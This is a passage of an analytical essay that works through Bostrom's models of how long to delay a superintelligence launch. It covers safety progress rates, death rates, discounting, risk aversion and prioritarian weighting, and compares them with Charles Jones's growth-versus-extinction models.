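*p∗ = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

Steady progress brings the risk down from p₀ to this threshold after

*t∗ = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

years, which is Bostrom's formula for the best wait. If today's risk is already at or below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6%. Reaching it takes about 8 months if the risk from launching today is 20%, and 9.4 years if it is 50%. In both cases the launch goes ahead with an 18.6% chance that everyone dies, because the starting risk changes only the length of the wait.

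Waiting gains far more when the starting risk is 50% than when it is 20%. Starting from 20%, an immediate launch gives 1,120 expected years, and the best wait, 8 months, adds about ten months to that. Any wait longer than about 16 months is worse than no wait, but the loss is small at first. A five-year wait gives 1,094 years, about 2% less than the best. Starting from 50%, an immediate launch gives 700 expected years and the best wait gives 910. A twenty-year wait, more than twice the best length, gives 813, which is still much better than launching immediately. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is particularly good advice when the starting risk is near the threshold.

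### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The table below reproduces part of Bostrom's results for different starting risks. The second column, which is not in his table, gives the launch threshold from the formula.

| Safety progress per year | Launch threshold | Wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None | None | None |
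| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

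Bostrom's published table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress, the same as the cell beside it. A reader who rebuilt the model found that this was a misprint and that the formula gives 31.4 years, which is the figure used here.

If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, a 50% risk falls by half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5% of people die. Launching at once is better, so the threshold is high when progress is slow. With no progress at all, the threshold is 97.1%, as in the launch-or-never model, because waiting only reduces the number of people who live to see the launch.

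When safety work progresses quickly, most of the risk is soon gone. If the work cuts risk by 90% a year, a 50% risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so a third year could remove less than half a percentage point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same effects in a model of how much danger a month's slowdown in research removes. More productive safety work removes more danger each month but leaves less for later months to remove.

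The longest waits come at intermediate rates of safety progress. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when safety improves by nearly 8% a year. With a starting risk of 20%, it is 3.3 years, when safety improves by about 24% a year. On Bostrom's assumptions, then, someone who puts today's risk at 20% could not justify a four-year pause, whatever steady rate of progress they expect.

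Haggstrom drew attention to the advice to launch immediately even at a 95% risk. That advice appears only in the top row of this table, which assumes that safety work never achieves anything. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years averages 70 years, which is more than the 40 expected without a launch, and waiting would not make the launch any safer. If safety improves by even 0.1% a year, the best launch date is 17 years away. Most people would surely still refuse the gamble in the top row, which means they reject average life expectancy as the basis for the decision.

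It is hard to say which row applies to the real world. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, weighs an extra month of waiting as Bostrom does and notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan therefore relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which imply that a laboratory putting all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, a fall of about 94% a year. If the same rate applied to Bostrom's single launch, the best wait from a 20% risk would be about 13 months. From the same starting point, a person who thinks the real rate is 1% a year should launch immediately, and one who thinks it is 24% should wait more than three years. A short wait can therefore be best either because risk falls too slowly to justify waiting or because it falls so fast that a long wait is unnecessary,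 and two people who agree on a short wait may disagree about how much safety research helps.

### The death rate in the model

The launch threshold at 10% progress is as high as 18.6% because the model's death rate is high. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses nearly the same rule, but with the yearly risk of human extinction from other causes in place of the death rate. If that risk is 0.1% a year and safety again improves by 10%, the threshold is only about 1%. The paper warned that people who cared mainly about their own survival would use a larger number and accept a more dangerous launch. Bostrom in effect uses that larger number for everyone now alive.

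His annual hazard of 2.5%, however, is too high. It would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, while the actual death rate is 0.75% by Bostrom's own count and 0.77% by INED's.

The discrepancy comes from turning an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk. Most people die old, so a population with an average of 40 years left may still lose few members in the next ten. At a constant yearly risk of 2.5%, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years, compared with about 7% at today's death rate.

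For a decision about a short pause, the deaths that matter are the ones that happen during it. Everyone who lives to see a successful launch gains the same 1,400 years, whether they are 20 or 85, so the loss from waiting depends on how many people die first. That makes the present death rate a better guide than the average time left. Bostrom does not calculate this case, but his formulas make it easy to do. With a hazard of 0.76%, midway between the two figures above, the launch threshold at 10% progress falls from 18.6% to 6.1%. The waits change as follows:

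| Safety progress per year | Starting risk | Best wait, 2.5% hazard | Best wait, 0.76% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 11.3 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 20.0 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 20% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 90% | 50% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

So the 8-month wait becomes about eleven years. At a death rate of 0.76%, launching after 8 months gives 1,134 expected years and launching after eleven years gives 1,217. That gain of 83 years is much larger than the ten months gained in the original example.

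Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate will rise above 0.76% as the population ages. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* reports that the global rate will rise after 2026. The rate among people alive today will rise faster, since they all grow older and no newborns join them. The threshold formula still works when the death rate changes, as long as m₀ is the rate at launch. If the rate among people now alive is 0.9% at launch, the best wait is 9.6 years, and if it is 1%, the best wait is 8.6 years.

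Ageing would shorten the twenty-year wait in the table by more. A constant annual death rate of 0.76% cannot describe whole lifetimes, because it would give the average person another 132 years. But the death rate among people now alive would probably take several decades to climb to 2.5%, the figure Bostrom applies from the first day.

One could defend the higher figure by citing dangers that would remain during a pause, such as war or the misuse of existing AI. To account for the difference, those dangers would have to kill an extra 1.7% of the world's population every year on average, or more than 140 million people. A few people might expect that many deaths, but they would need to argue for it separately.

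Bostrom's conclusion that the best waits are usually short holds up well if safety improves by 50% a year or more, because the correction then adds less than two years. The conclusion is much weaker at 10% a year, where the correction lengthens a wait of months to about a decade. His later models, which add discounting and risk aversion, change the waits again.

### The break-even risk reduction

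The equation that produced the launch threshold also shows how much safety a further year must bring. The catastrophe probability falls at a rate of r × p a year, and waiting is worthwhile as long as that is more than

*break-even risk reduction = m₀(1 − p) − m₁*

| Catastrophe probability now | Break-even per year, 2.5% hazard | Break-even per year, 0.76% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.30 points | 0.65 points |
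| 20% | 1.93 points | 0.54 points |
| 50% | 1.18 points | 0.31 points |
| 80% | 0.43 points | 0.08 points |

These figures explain why the wait in the first worked example was so short. When the risk is 20%, progress of 10% a year lowers it at a rate of 2.1 points a year, just above the 1.93 needed to justify waiting, so the wait ends once progress slows slightly. With the real death rate, only about half a point a year is needed, and progress takes eleven years to become that slow.

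The break-even figure is useful to someone who can't predict how quickly safety research will advance over the next decade. A government deciding whether to extend a pause by a year could ask its advisers whether the extra year would lower a 20% risk by at least half a percentage point. This comparison can mislead if the large gains in safety come after that year. It is also hard to make, because people who study the risk disagree about whether it is nearer 5% or 50%, and none of them can measure a change of half a point. In practice, the advisers would have to judge whether the year's research was likely to solve an important problem, in which case it would probably lower the risk by more than half a point.

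### Whether the 1,400 years are arbitrary

A reader complained that the 1,400-year figure seemed arbitrary. Bostrom could as easily have chosen a million or a billion years, the reader argued, which would have made immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate how life expectancy could rise despite a high risk. He added that in his fuller models, even a billion years would not make immediate launch the best choice in every case.

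He could have defended the basic model too. With 10% safety progress and his original 2.5% hazard, the formula gives these waits:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 11.5% | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 200 years | 15.3% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
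| 1 billion years | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

Raising the assumed life after launch from 1,400 years to a billion brings the launch forward by only about three months. Of the 49 combinations in Bostrom's full table, just two switch to immediate launch, both with a starting risk of at least 95% and almost no safety progress. A longer life after launch makes dying in a failed launch and dying while waiting worse in the same proportion. Once that life is long enough, the two effects cancel, so its exact length hardly matters.

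If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait would rise from 8 months to nearly 11 years. The short wait therefore depends on the possibility of a cure for ageing, but the cure doesn't have to be likely. Suppose a successful launch has a 50% chance of leading to lives of 1,400 years, and that otherwise people live 60 more. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is then 11 months. If the chance of such long lives is only 10%, the best wait is 2.6 years. Even that 10% chance adds 140 years to the average, far more than everything else together, so launching fairly soon is still best in the model for someone who doubts that ageing is curable. The basic model leaves out risk aversion, which anyone uneasy about staking lives on an unlikely cure has good reason to consider.

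### Whether the launch would ever come

Another reader suspected that the model would postpone the launch forever. Suppose the best wait today is three years. A year from now, the people then alive will again have 40 years left on average, so repeating the calculation will again give a best wait of three years. The same will happen every year after that, and the launch will never take place.

The best wait depends on the probability of catastrophe as well as on how long people have left, and that probability falls during the wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years at first. After one year the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years. In general, a year of steady progress multiplies the starting risk p₀ by e^(−r), which shortens the best wait by exactly one year, so recalculating every year would give the same launch date.

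The launch date can slip if research makes less progress than expected. If the risk is still 50% after a year, and everyone still expects it to fall by 10% a year, the wait is again 9.4 years. The launch would be postponed forever only if people kept expecting progress that never came. If they lowered their forecast to 1% a year or less, the launch threshold would rise above 50%, and launching at once would be best under the model.

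The objection is partly right, because the group of people counted changes over time. A plan made today considers only people alive today, who will all be older on the launch date. A planner who repeats the calculation in ten years will also count the children born since, and because few children die, the death rate will be lower than the original plan assumed. For example, if the rate is 0.83% instead of 0.9%, the launch from a 20% starting risk comes about nine months later. This delay is modest, and the launch still happens because the risk falls.

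Bostrom describes ways in which a launch could be postponed indefinitely. People might put it off each time the date arrived, or the decision might always rest with people young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but is more concerned about what would happen if a single body controlled the timing.

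## How discounting, risk aversion and inequality change the best length

The basic model adds up years of life and counts each one equally, no matter when it comes or who lives it. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions, and for some starting points the best wait jumps between zero and several decades. The jumps are largest when safety research is slow. The table below follows one such case, a 50% catastrophe probability that falls by 1% a year, and each row keeps the adjustments from the rows above. The waits come from his tables, and the thresholds follow from his formulas.

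| What the model includes | Launch threshold | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 69.3% | None | 50% |
| 3% discounting | 37.3% | 29.1 years | 37.3% |
| Life twice as good after launch | 60.9% | None | 50% |
| Risk aversion of 0.26 | Varies with the wait | 4.4 years | 47.9% |

### Discounting

A discount rate makes later years count for less. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life now. The rate here represents pure time preference, or caring less about something simply because it happens later. Economists sometimes also use a discount rate to allow for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, but the model already includes that chance separately.

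Discounting shrinks a very long life much more than an ordinary one. The 1,400 years after a successful launch become worth about 33 years lived now, while the 40 years that people have left anyway become worth 18. A successful launch used to multiply the average life by 35, and now it doesn't even double it. The launch threshold falls accordingly. With ρ as the discount rate and the other symbols as before, it is

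*p∗ = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + ρ)*

At a 50% risk, launching at once gives an average of 16.3 discounted years, never launching gives 18.2, and launching after 29.1 years gives 18.6. Most of the gain from waiting therefore comes from not launching today, and eventually launching adds only 0.4 discounted years. With the model's high death rate, more than half of the people now alive would die during the 29.1-year wait.

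The length of the wait is also very sensitive to the discount rate. At 1.5% the wait is 3 years, and at 5% it is nearly 56. A planner using these figures has to decide whether to discount at all, and the case for discounting is weaker for a planner than for an individual. People may be impatient about their own lives, but that hardly shows that someone else's death in 2050 is less bad than a death this year.

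### A better life after the launch

In the third row, life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The 33 discounted years become 65, so even a 50% chance of them is worth far more than an ordinary life, and 1% a year of safety progress is too slow to be worth waiting for. If life becomes q times as good, the threshold is

*p∗ = [m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q] / (m₀ + r + ρ)*

The factor of two is illustrative rather than measured. In this case, immediate launch becomes best once life after superintelligence would be about 1.4 times as good, so a fairly small disagreement about how good that life would be is enough to change the best choice from waiting for years to launching now.

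Discounting can favour either waiting or launching soon, depending on how much a launch would improve the near future. An impatient person cares mostly about the next few decades. If those decades would be equally good with or without a launch, launching puts them at risk and offers only distant years in return, so impatience favours waiting. If they would be much better after a launch, impatience favours launching soon.

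Bostrom attributes this reversal to how much better life becomes, but in his formula it also depends on the speed of safety research. A higher discount rate brings the launch forward only if q is greater than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r. With 1% safety progress, life has to become more than 3.4 times as good, and with 10% progress, more than 1.2 times. In his tables for life twice as good, a higher discount rate can therefore lengthen or shorten the best wait. With an initial risk of 80% and 1% progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 21.9 years to 31.4. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% progress, the same change shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7.

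Even a future of unlimited value doesn't justify launching at every risk short of certain death. If the future after launch is infinitely good, ordinary years before it stop mattering, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching that future. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of a tenth, while deaths and discounting together take away about a twentieth, so waiting is better. If the risk falls by only a hundredth each year, the chance of success rises to just 50.5%, which is too small a gain to make up for the same loss of a twentieth.

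The threshold for an infinite prize is (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + r + ρ), which is 34% with 10% progress and 85% with 1%. So once the assumed value of life after superintelligence is high enough, raising it further should not change the best timing.

### Risk aversion

The first three rows of the table treat a life that is twice as long, after discounting, as twice as valuable. As Bostrom points out, few people would bet their lives on a coin flip in order to double the years they have left. He represents this reluctance with a utility function in which each additional year is worth less than the one before:

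*u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)*

Here x is the number of discounted quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a person lives from now on, and γ measures risk aversion. If γ is zero, every QALY counts the same. To compare launch dates, the planner averages u(x) over success and failure instead of averaging x.

The figure of 0.26 comes from health economics. Health economists have asked people to choose between lives of different lengths and fitted the answers with t^α, where t is the length of the life. Estimates of α typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom takes 0.74 as his middle value, which gives 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. This is mild risk aversion. A person with that value would refuse a coin flip between death and twice their remaining years, but would accept one for just over two and a half times as many, which plenty of people would surely refuse.

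With risk aversion added, the best wait is 4.4 years, but the risk falls only from 50% to 47.9% in that time. Safety is only part of the reason to wait. The function counts life from today, so a person of seventy who dies tomorrow has an x of almost zero, and the first few years from now are extremely valuable. The planner lets people have some of those years before taking the gamble. By the same formula, the best wait would be about 20 months even if safety never improved. (Bostrom's table lists immediate launch in its no-progress row, apparently because that row compares only launching now with never launching.)

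The 4.4-year wait therefore depends heavily on how the function behaves near zero. Bostrom also tries an exponential utility function, which is much less steep there and makes launching at once the best choice. He prefers the power function because it usually fits people's answers better. With the power function, a γ of 0.15 gives a wait of about a year and 0.35 gives 7.1 years. At 0.5, which is outside the range he considers, the wait would be about 11 years.

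The model may also count impatience twice. People who value the fortieth year of a life less than the fourth may be risk-averse or impatient, and the discount rate already accounts for impatience. If part of the measured curvature is impatience, a γ of 0.26 is too high for this use.

### When these choices matter

The adjustments have much less effect if safety research is fast. All the waits below start from a 50% risk.

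| Safety progress per year | Length of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 142.3 years | None | 1.9 years |
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

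Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the overall picture. That conclusion is fair for the lower three rows, where people with quite different attitudes to time and risk would choose launch dates within a few years of each other, but in the upper two rows their dates could differ by decades.

The risk at launch also depends largely on the speed of research. With every adjustment included and a starting risk of 50%, the risk at launch is 20.6% if safety improves by 10% a year and 4.2% if it improves by 50% a year. Risk aversion lowers these figures only slightly.

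All of these waits use the model's death rate of 2.5%, but the real rate is about 0.76%. Using the real rate, the best wait at a 50% risk when life would be twice as good (the third row of the first table) rises from zero to about seven years. Adding risk aversion lengthens it to well over a decade. The ageing of the present population would shorten both waits somewhat, but the model favours immediate launch in this case because its death rate is too high.

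### Who gains from an early launch

Few people face the average death rate. In the basic model with 10% safety progress, the launch threshold is 48% for an 85-year-old with a mortality hazard of 10% a year, and 1.2% for a 40-year-old with a hazard of 0.2%. The thresholds differ because the older person is far more likely to die before a delayed launch. At a 20% risk, the 85-year-old does best if the launch happens today, while the 40-year-old does best if it happens many years from now, though the younger person's threshold will rise with age.

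People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose. With 3% discounting and 1% safety progress, the threshold is 61% for someone whose life would become twice as good and 80% if it would become ten times as good. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable should.

This describes people's own interests, which may differ from what they want. A grandmother may prefer a later, safer launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her son may prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

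Poor people's low quality of life is a stronger reason to keep a pause short than their low life expectancy. Poor countries have younger populations, which might give their citizens more time to wait. Bostrom replies that people in rich countries still have more years left on average, because the difference in life expectancy at birth can exceed 25 years. But for a short pause, the present death rate matters more than the years left, and it is higher in Europe than in Africa, so on mortality alone the average European has more reason to hurry. Poor people may still gain more from a launch because their lives could improve more, if the benefits reach them.

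### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off the person who receives it. This is different from the idea that a hundred dollars usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. In Bostrom's example, the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so the money would help both equally, but a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person. In choosing a launch date, a prioritarian would give extra weight to people who are doing badly now. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best wait, because those people tend to gain from an earlier launch.

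Giving more weight to people at high risk of dying could shorten the best wait considerably. Suppose a tenth of the population has a 5% chance of dying each year and everyone else has a 0.29% chance, which averages out to about the real death rate. Starting from a 20% risk with 10% safety progress, the best wait is 11.3 years if everyone counts equally. If people in the first group count three times as much, the weighted death rate nearly doubles and the best wait falls to about five years. This calculation ignores changes in the two groups over time.

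Whether the old should get that extra weight depends on what makes someone badly off. Bostrom considers four ways to take length of life into account.

| What makes a person worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Fewer years lived so far | The young | Later |
| A shorter life in total | Older people in rich countries; unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries |
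| Dying before about seventy | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. Two people, aged 10 and 20, have a genetic condition that will kill both at 30. There is one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. The third measure gives them equal claims, because both will die at 30 without the treatment.

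In rich countries, the third measure favours older people. If past gains in life expectancy continue, people there who are now around 80 will have the shortest total lives. Children can expect to benefit from many decades of medical progress, and anyone who has reached 100 has already lived longer than most. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and Bostrom leaves open which age group the measure favours.

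These measures are based on how people would fare without AGI. A prioritarian could instead judge how well off people are by how their lives actually turn out. The worst off would then include children and young adults who die in a failed launch. About half of the dead would be in their early thirties or younger, whereas the people who die during a pause are mostly much older. Giving priority to the worse off this way would favour a longer wait. The claim that prioritarianism supports launching sooner therefore depends on assigning the weights before anyone knows how the launch goes.

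### Whether seventy years are enough

The fourth measure, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", has the greatest effect on timing. It treats dying before about seventy as bad but living much longer as adding little, so a cure for ageing loses most of its value, though a better quality of life would still count. Old people would therefore gain little from a quick launch, while young people could lose a lot if it failed. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later.

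He argues that the view confuses old age with the frailty and loneliness that often come with it. If a successful launch restored people to full health among friends who were also staying alive, he sees no reason why their years should stop being valuable at seventy. He also cites evidence that old people value their lives even now. In a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance.

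This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that life after seventy is worth almost nothing. But the patients were weighing more time against better health late in life, and nobody asked them to compare their own deaths with the death of a 20-year-old. An 85-year-old can want very much to go on living and still think that a young person who dies loses something more important.

Under a related view in medical ethics, known as "fair innings", people who would die before reaching a normal lifespan would miss their fair share of life and so have a stronger claim to help. Bostrom distinguishes this view from the full cup in a footnote, partly because the fair share would grow if everyone began living to 500. His argument about frailty does not count against fair innings, because that view does not hold that an old person's years are worth little. Fair innings would still favour protecting the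 young from a dangerous launch.

A moderate version of the "full cup" view would change the best timing only modestly. If each year after seventy counted for a tenth as much, 1,400 more years would still be worth at least 140 full years. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the basic model then gives a best wait of three or four years instead of eight months. These grounds would justify waiting for decades only if the extra years were worth almost nothing, and Bostrom's objections are strongest against that position.

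### Growth and the risk of extinction

Longer life is the main benefit in Bostrom's models, but the Stanford economist Charles Jones started from economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of destroying humanity. If growth is g and the yearly risk is δ, after T years consumption is e^(gT) times what it was, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that the growth and the risk all come at once and that survivors live at the new level of consumption forever.

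The planner compares another year of growth with another year of risk. American policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, and the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, so the planner keeps the AI running. As people become richer, they value each year of life more, and once it is worth ten years of consumption, the loss equals the gain and the planner stops. If the risk is 2%, the loss starts at 12%, and the planner never turns the AI on. Jones chose both risk figures purely as illustrations.

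How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly people get used up on extra consumption, so to speak: on how much less each additional dollar is worth than the last. Jones measures this with the same kind of function as Bostrom, and also calls the parameter γ, but he applies it to consumption in a single year. The length of a life counts in full. His values of 1 to 3 are therefore not comparable with Bostrom's 0.26. With a yearly risk of 1%, he finds:

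| Utility of consumption | How long to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, however rich people already are, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for enormous wealth. When the risk-aversion parameter γ is 2 or more, consumption can raise the value of a year of life only up to a limit. On Jones's scale, the average American's year is worth 6 and the limit is 7 when γ is 2, so even unlimited wealth would improve that person's year by only a sixth.

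His second model adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and a death rate of 1%. The planner now chooses between adopting AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, and never adopting it. The figures below are the highest extinction risks the planner would accept.

| Utility of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
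|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, a lower death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people live, whereas the returns to wealth diminish quickly. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, this makes a life worth a third more, which would by itself justify a 25% risk of extinction.

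This supports Bostrom's decision to base his case on medicine. It also means someone who expects AI to make people rich without greatly extending their lives should accept very little risk, unless they think the value of extra money falls as slowly as logarithmic utility implies.

Under Jones's ceiling, the average American's life could become at most 1.17 times as good if wealth were the only improvement and γ were 2, whereas Bostrom assumes life could become twice as good. With 50% risk, 1% progress and 3% discounting, replacing Bostrom's figure with 1.17 changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting about 12 years. For someone who consumes a quarter as much as the average American, life could become 2.3 times as good, and launching immediately would be best. Jones's function leaves out better health and companionship, which could raise either figure.

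The same function gives wrong results for the very poor. With γ at 2, it implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead, which is plainly false for many people. Jones is probably right that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on growth, but the function cannot show how much more.

The effect of discounting also changes direction in this model, depending on whether AI extends lives. Jones's planner counts people not yet born, so a lower discount rate gives more weight to later generations. If AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years of life, cutting the rate from 1% to −0.45% lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because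 later generations would live longer too. The 91% partly reflects an assumption that births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan.

### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Neither model can be used to determine when to launch, because in both the risk is the same whenever the AI starts. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced, and that his calculations apply once it can't. Bostrom points to another writer's extension, which adds ordinary growth outside the AI period and safety progress during a pause.

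Ordinary growth makes the planner more cautious, because people will become richer anyway. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and the discount rate is 4%. With logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, the planner runs Jones's AI for 15 years instead of 40. With γ at 2, the planner no longer runs it at all.

A pause can then be worthwhile if it makes the AI safer. Suppose an AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a yearly extinction risk that starts at 1% and falls by about a tenth for each year of pausing. If γ is 2, the best pause lasts about five years at a 4% discount rate and about fifteen at 2%. The higher rate shortens the pause because in this version the AI improves living standards soon after launch but doesn't extend lives.

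Compared with starting the AI at once, the five-year pause raises total welfare by about 0.2% and the fifteen-year pause by about 1%. These gains are small because the planner can already limit the danger by running the AI for only a few years and then switching it off. Nobody could switch off a superintelligence that had escaped human control, so the model probably understates the value of a pause before an irreversible launch.

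In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers spending money to reduce the danger. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that would be more than 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

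The calculation gives the value of removing the risk, so spending that much makes sense only if the money would eliminate it. If money can speed up safety research, it could also reduce the need for delay. In Bostrom's risk-averse model with a starting risk of 50%, raising safety progress from 10% to 50% a year cuts the best wait from 8.4 years to 3.6, and the risk at launch is about a fifth as high.

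## Why the best time to pause may be near human-level AI

In the models so far, safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion every year. Bostrom instead expects the pace to vary a great deal. He thinks research will go fastest just after someone has built an AGI-capable system and before anyone has deployed it, and he calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". If he is right, a month's pause at that point would reduce the risk of a launch much more than a month's pause today.

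His reason is that researchers would be able to study the real system. Until AGI exists, nobody knows what algorithms it will use, so researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run it in a closed environment, look for failures while raising its abilities slowly, test forms of oversight on it, and use it for safety research. They will probably solve the easiest problems first, so the burst of progress will fade.

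### How fast the risk falls

Bostrom's multiphase model starts with a period before AGI, lasting 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, in which the catastrophe probability falls by 5% or 10% a year. Then AGI becomes available, and a planner can hold it back for as long as that seems worthwhile. He assumes the following rates for the pause:

| Time since AGI | Safety progress per year | Risk at the end, from 20% | Risk at the end, from 50% | Points removed per month, from 20% |
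|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 34.8% | 1.7 |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 0.3 |
| Next five years, slow research | 5% | 8.1% | 20.2% | 0.04 |
| Next five years, faster research | 10% | 6.2% | 15.4% | 0.07 |
| All later years | 2% | | | Under 0.02 |

If the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year, about 70% of it remains after 3.6 months, or 0.3 years (0.3^0.3 ≈ 0.70). The next year removes a quarter of the remaining risk, leaving 52% of the original, so the first 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half. The five years after that remove only another 12% of the original risk, or 21% if research is faster.

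Bostrom assumes that research before AGI reduces the risk by 5% a year, so a month of work takes less than 0.1 percentage points off a 20% risk. A month of work just after AGI reduces the risk about twenty times as much. The case for pausing late depends on this difference, but Bostrom has no measurements to support it. He chose the rates and lengths to illustrate a qualitative picture.

### How long the pause would last

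Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight combinations of these assumptions. He keeps the 2.5% death rate, 3% discount rate, doubled quality of life and mild risk aversion from his earlier models. The starting risk is the risk before any further safety work, which removes part of it by the time AGI arrives.

| Years until AGI | Research before AGI and in the five-year phase | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
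|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0 | 10% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 5% a year | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 | 10% a year | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 5% a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
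| 10 | 10% a year | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 5% a year | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% a year | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

His full table also covers starting risks of 1% and 99%, which makes 56 results. The best pause is 1.3 years or less in 43 of them and at most 6.3 years in the rest.

Of the 44 results that include a pause, 32 are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the times when the assumed phases end.

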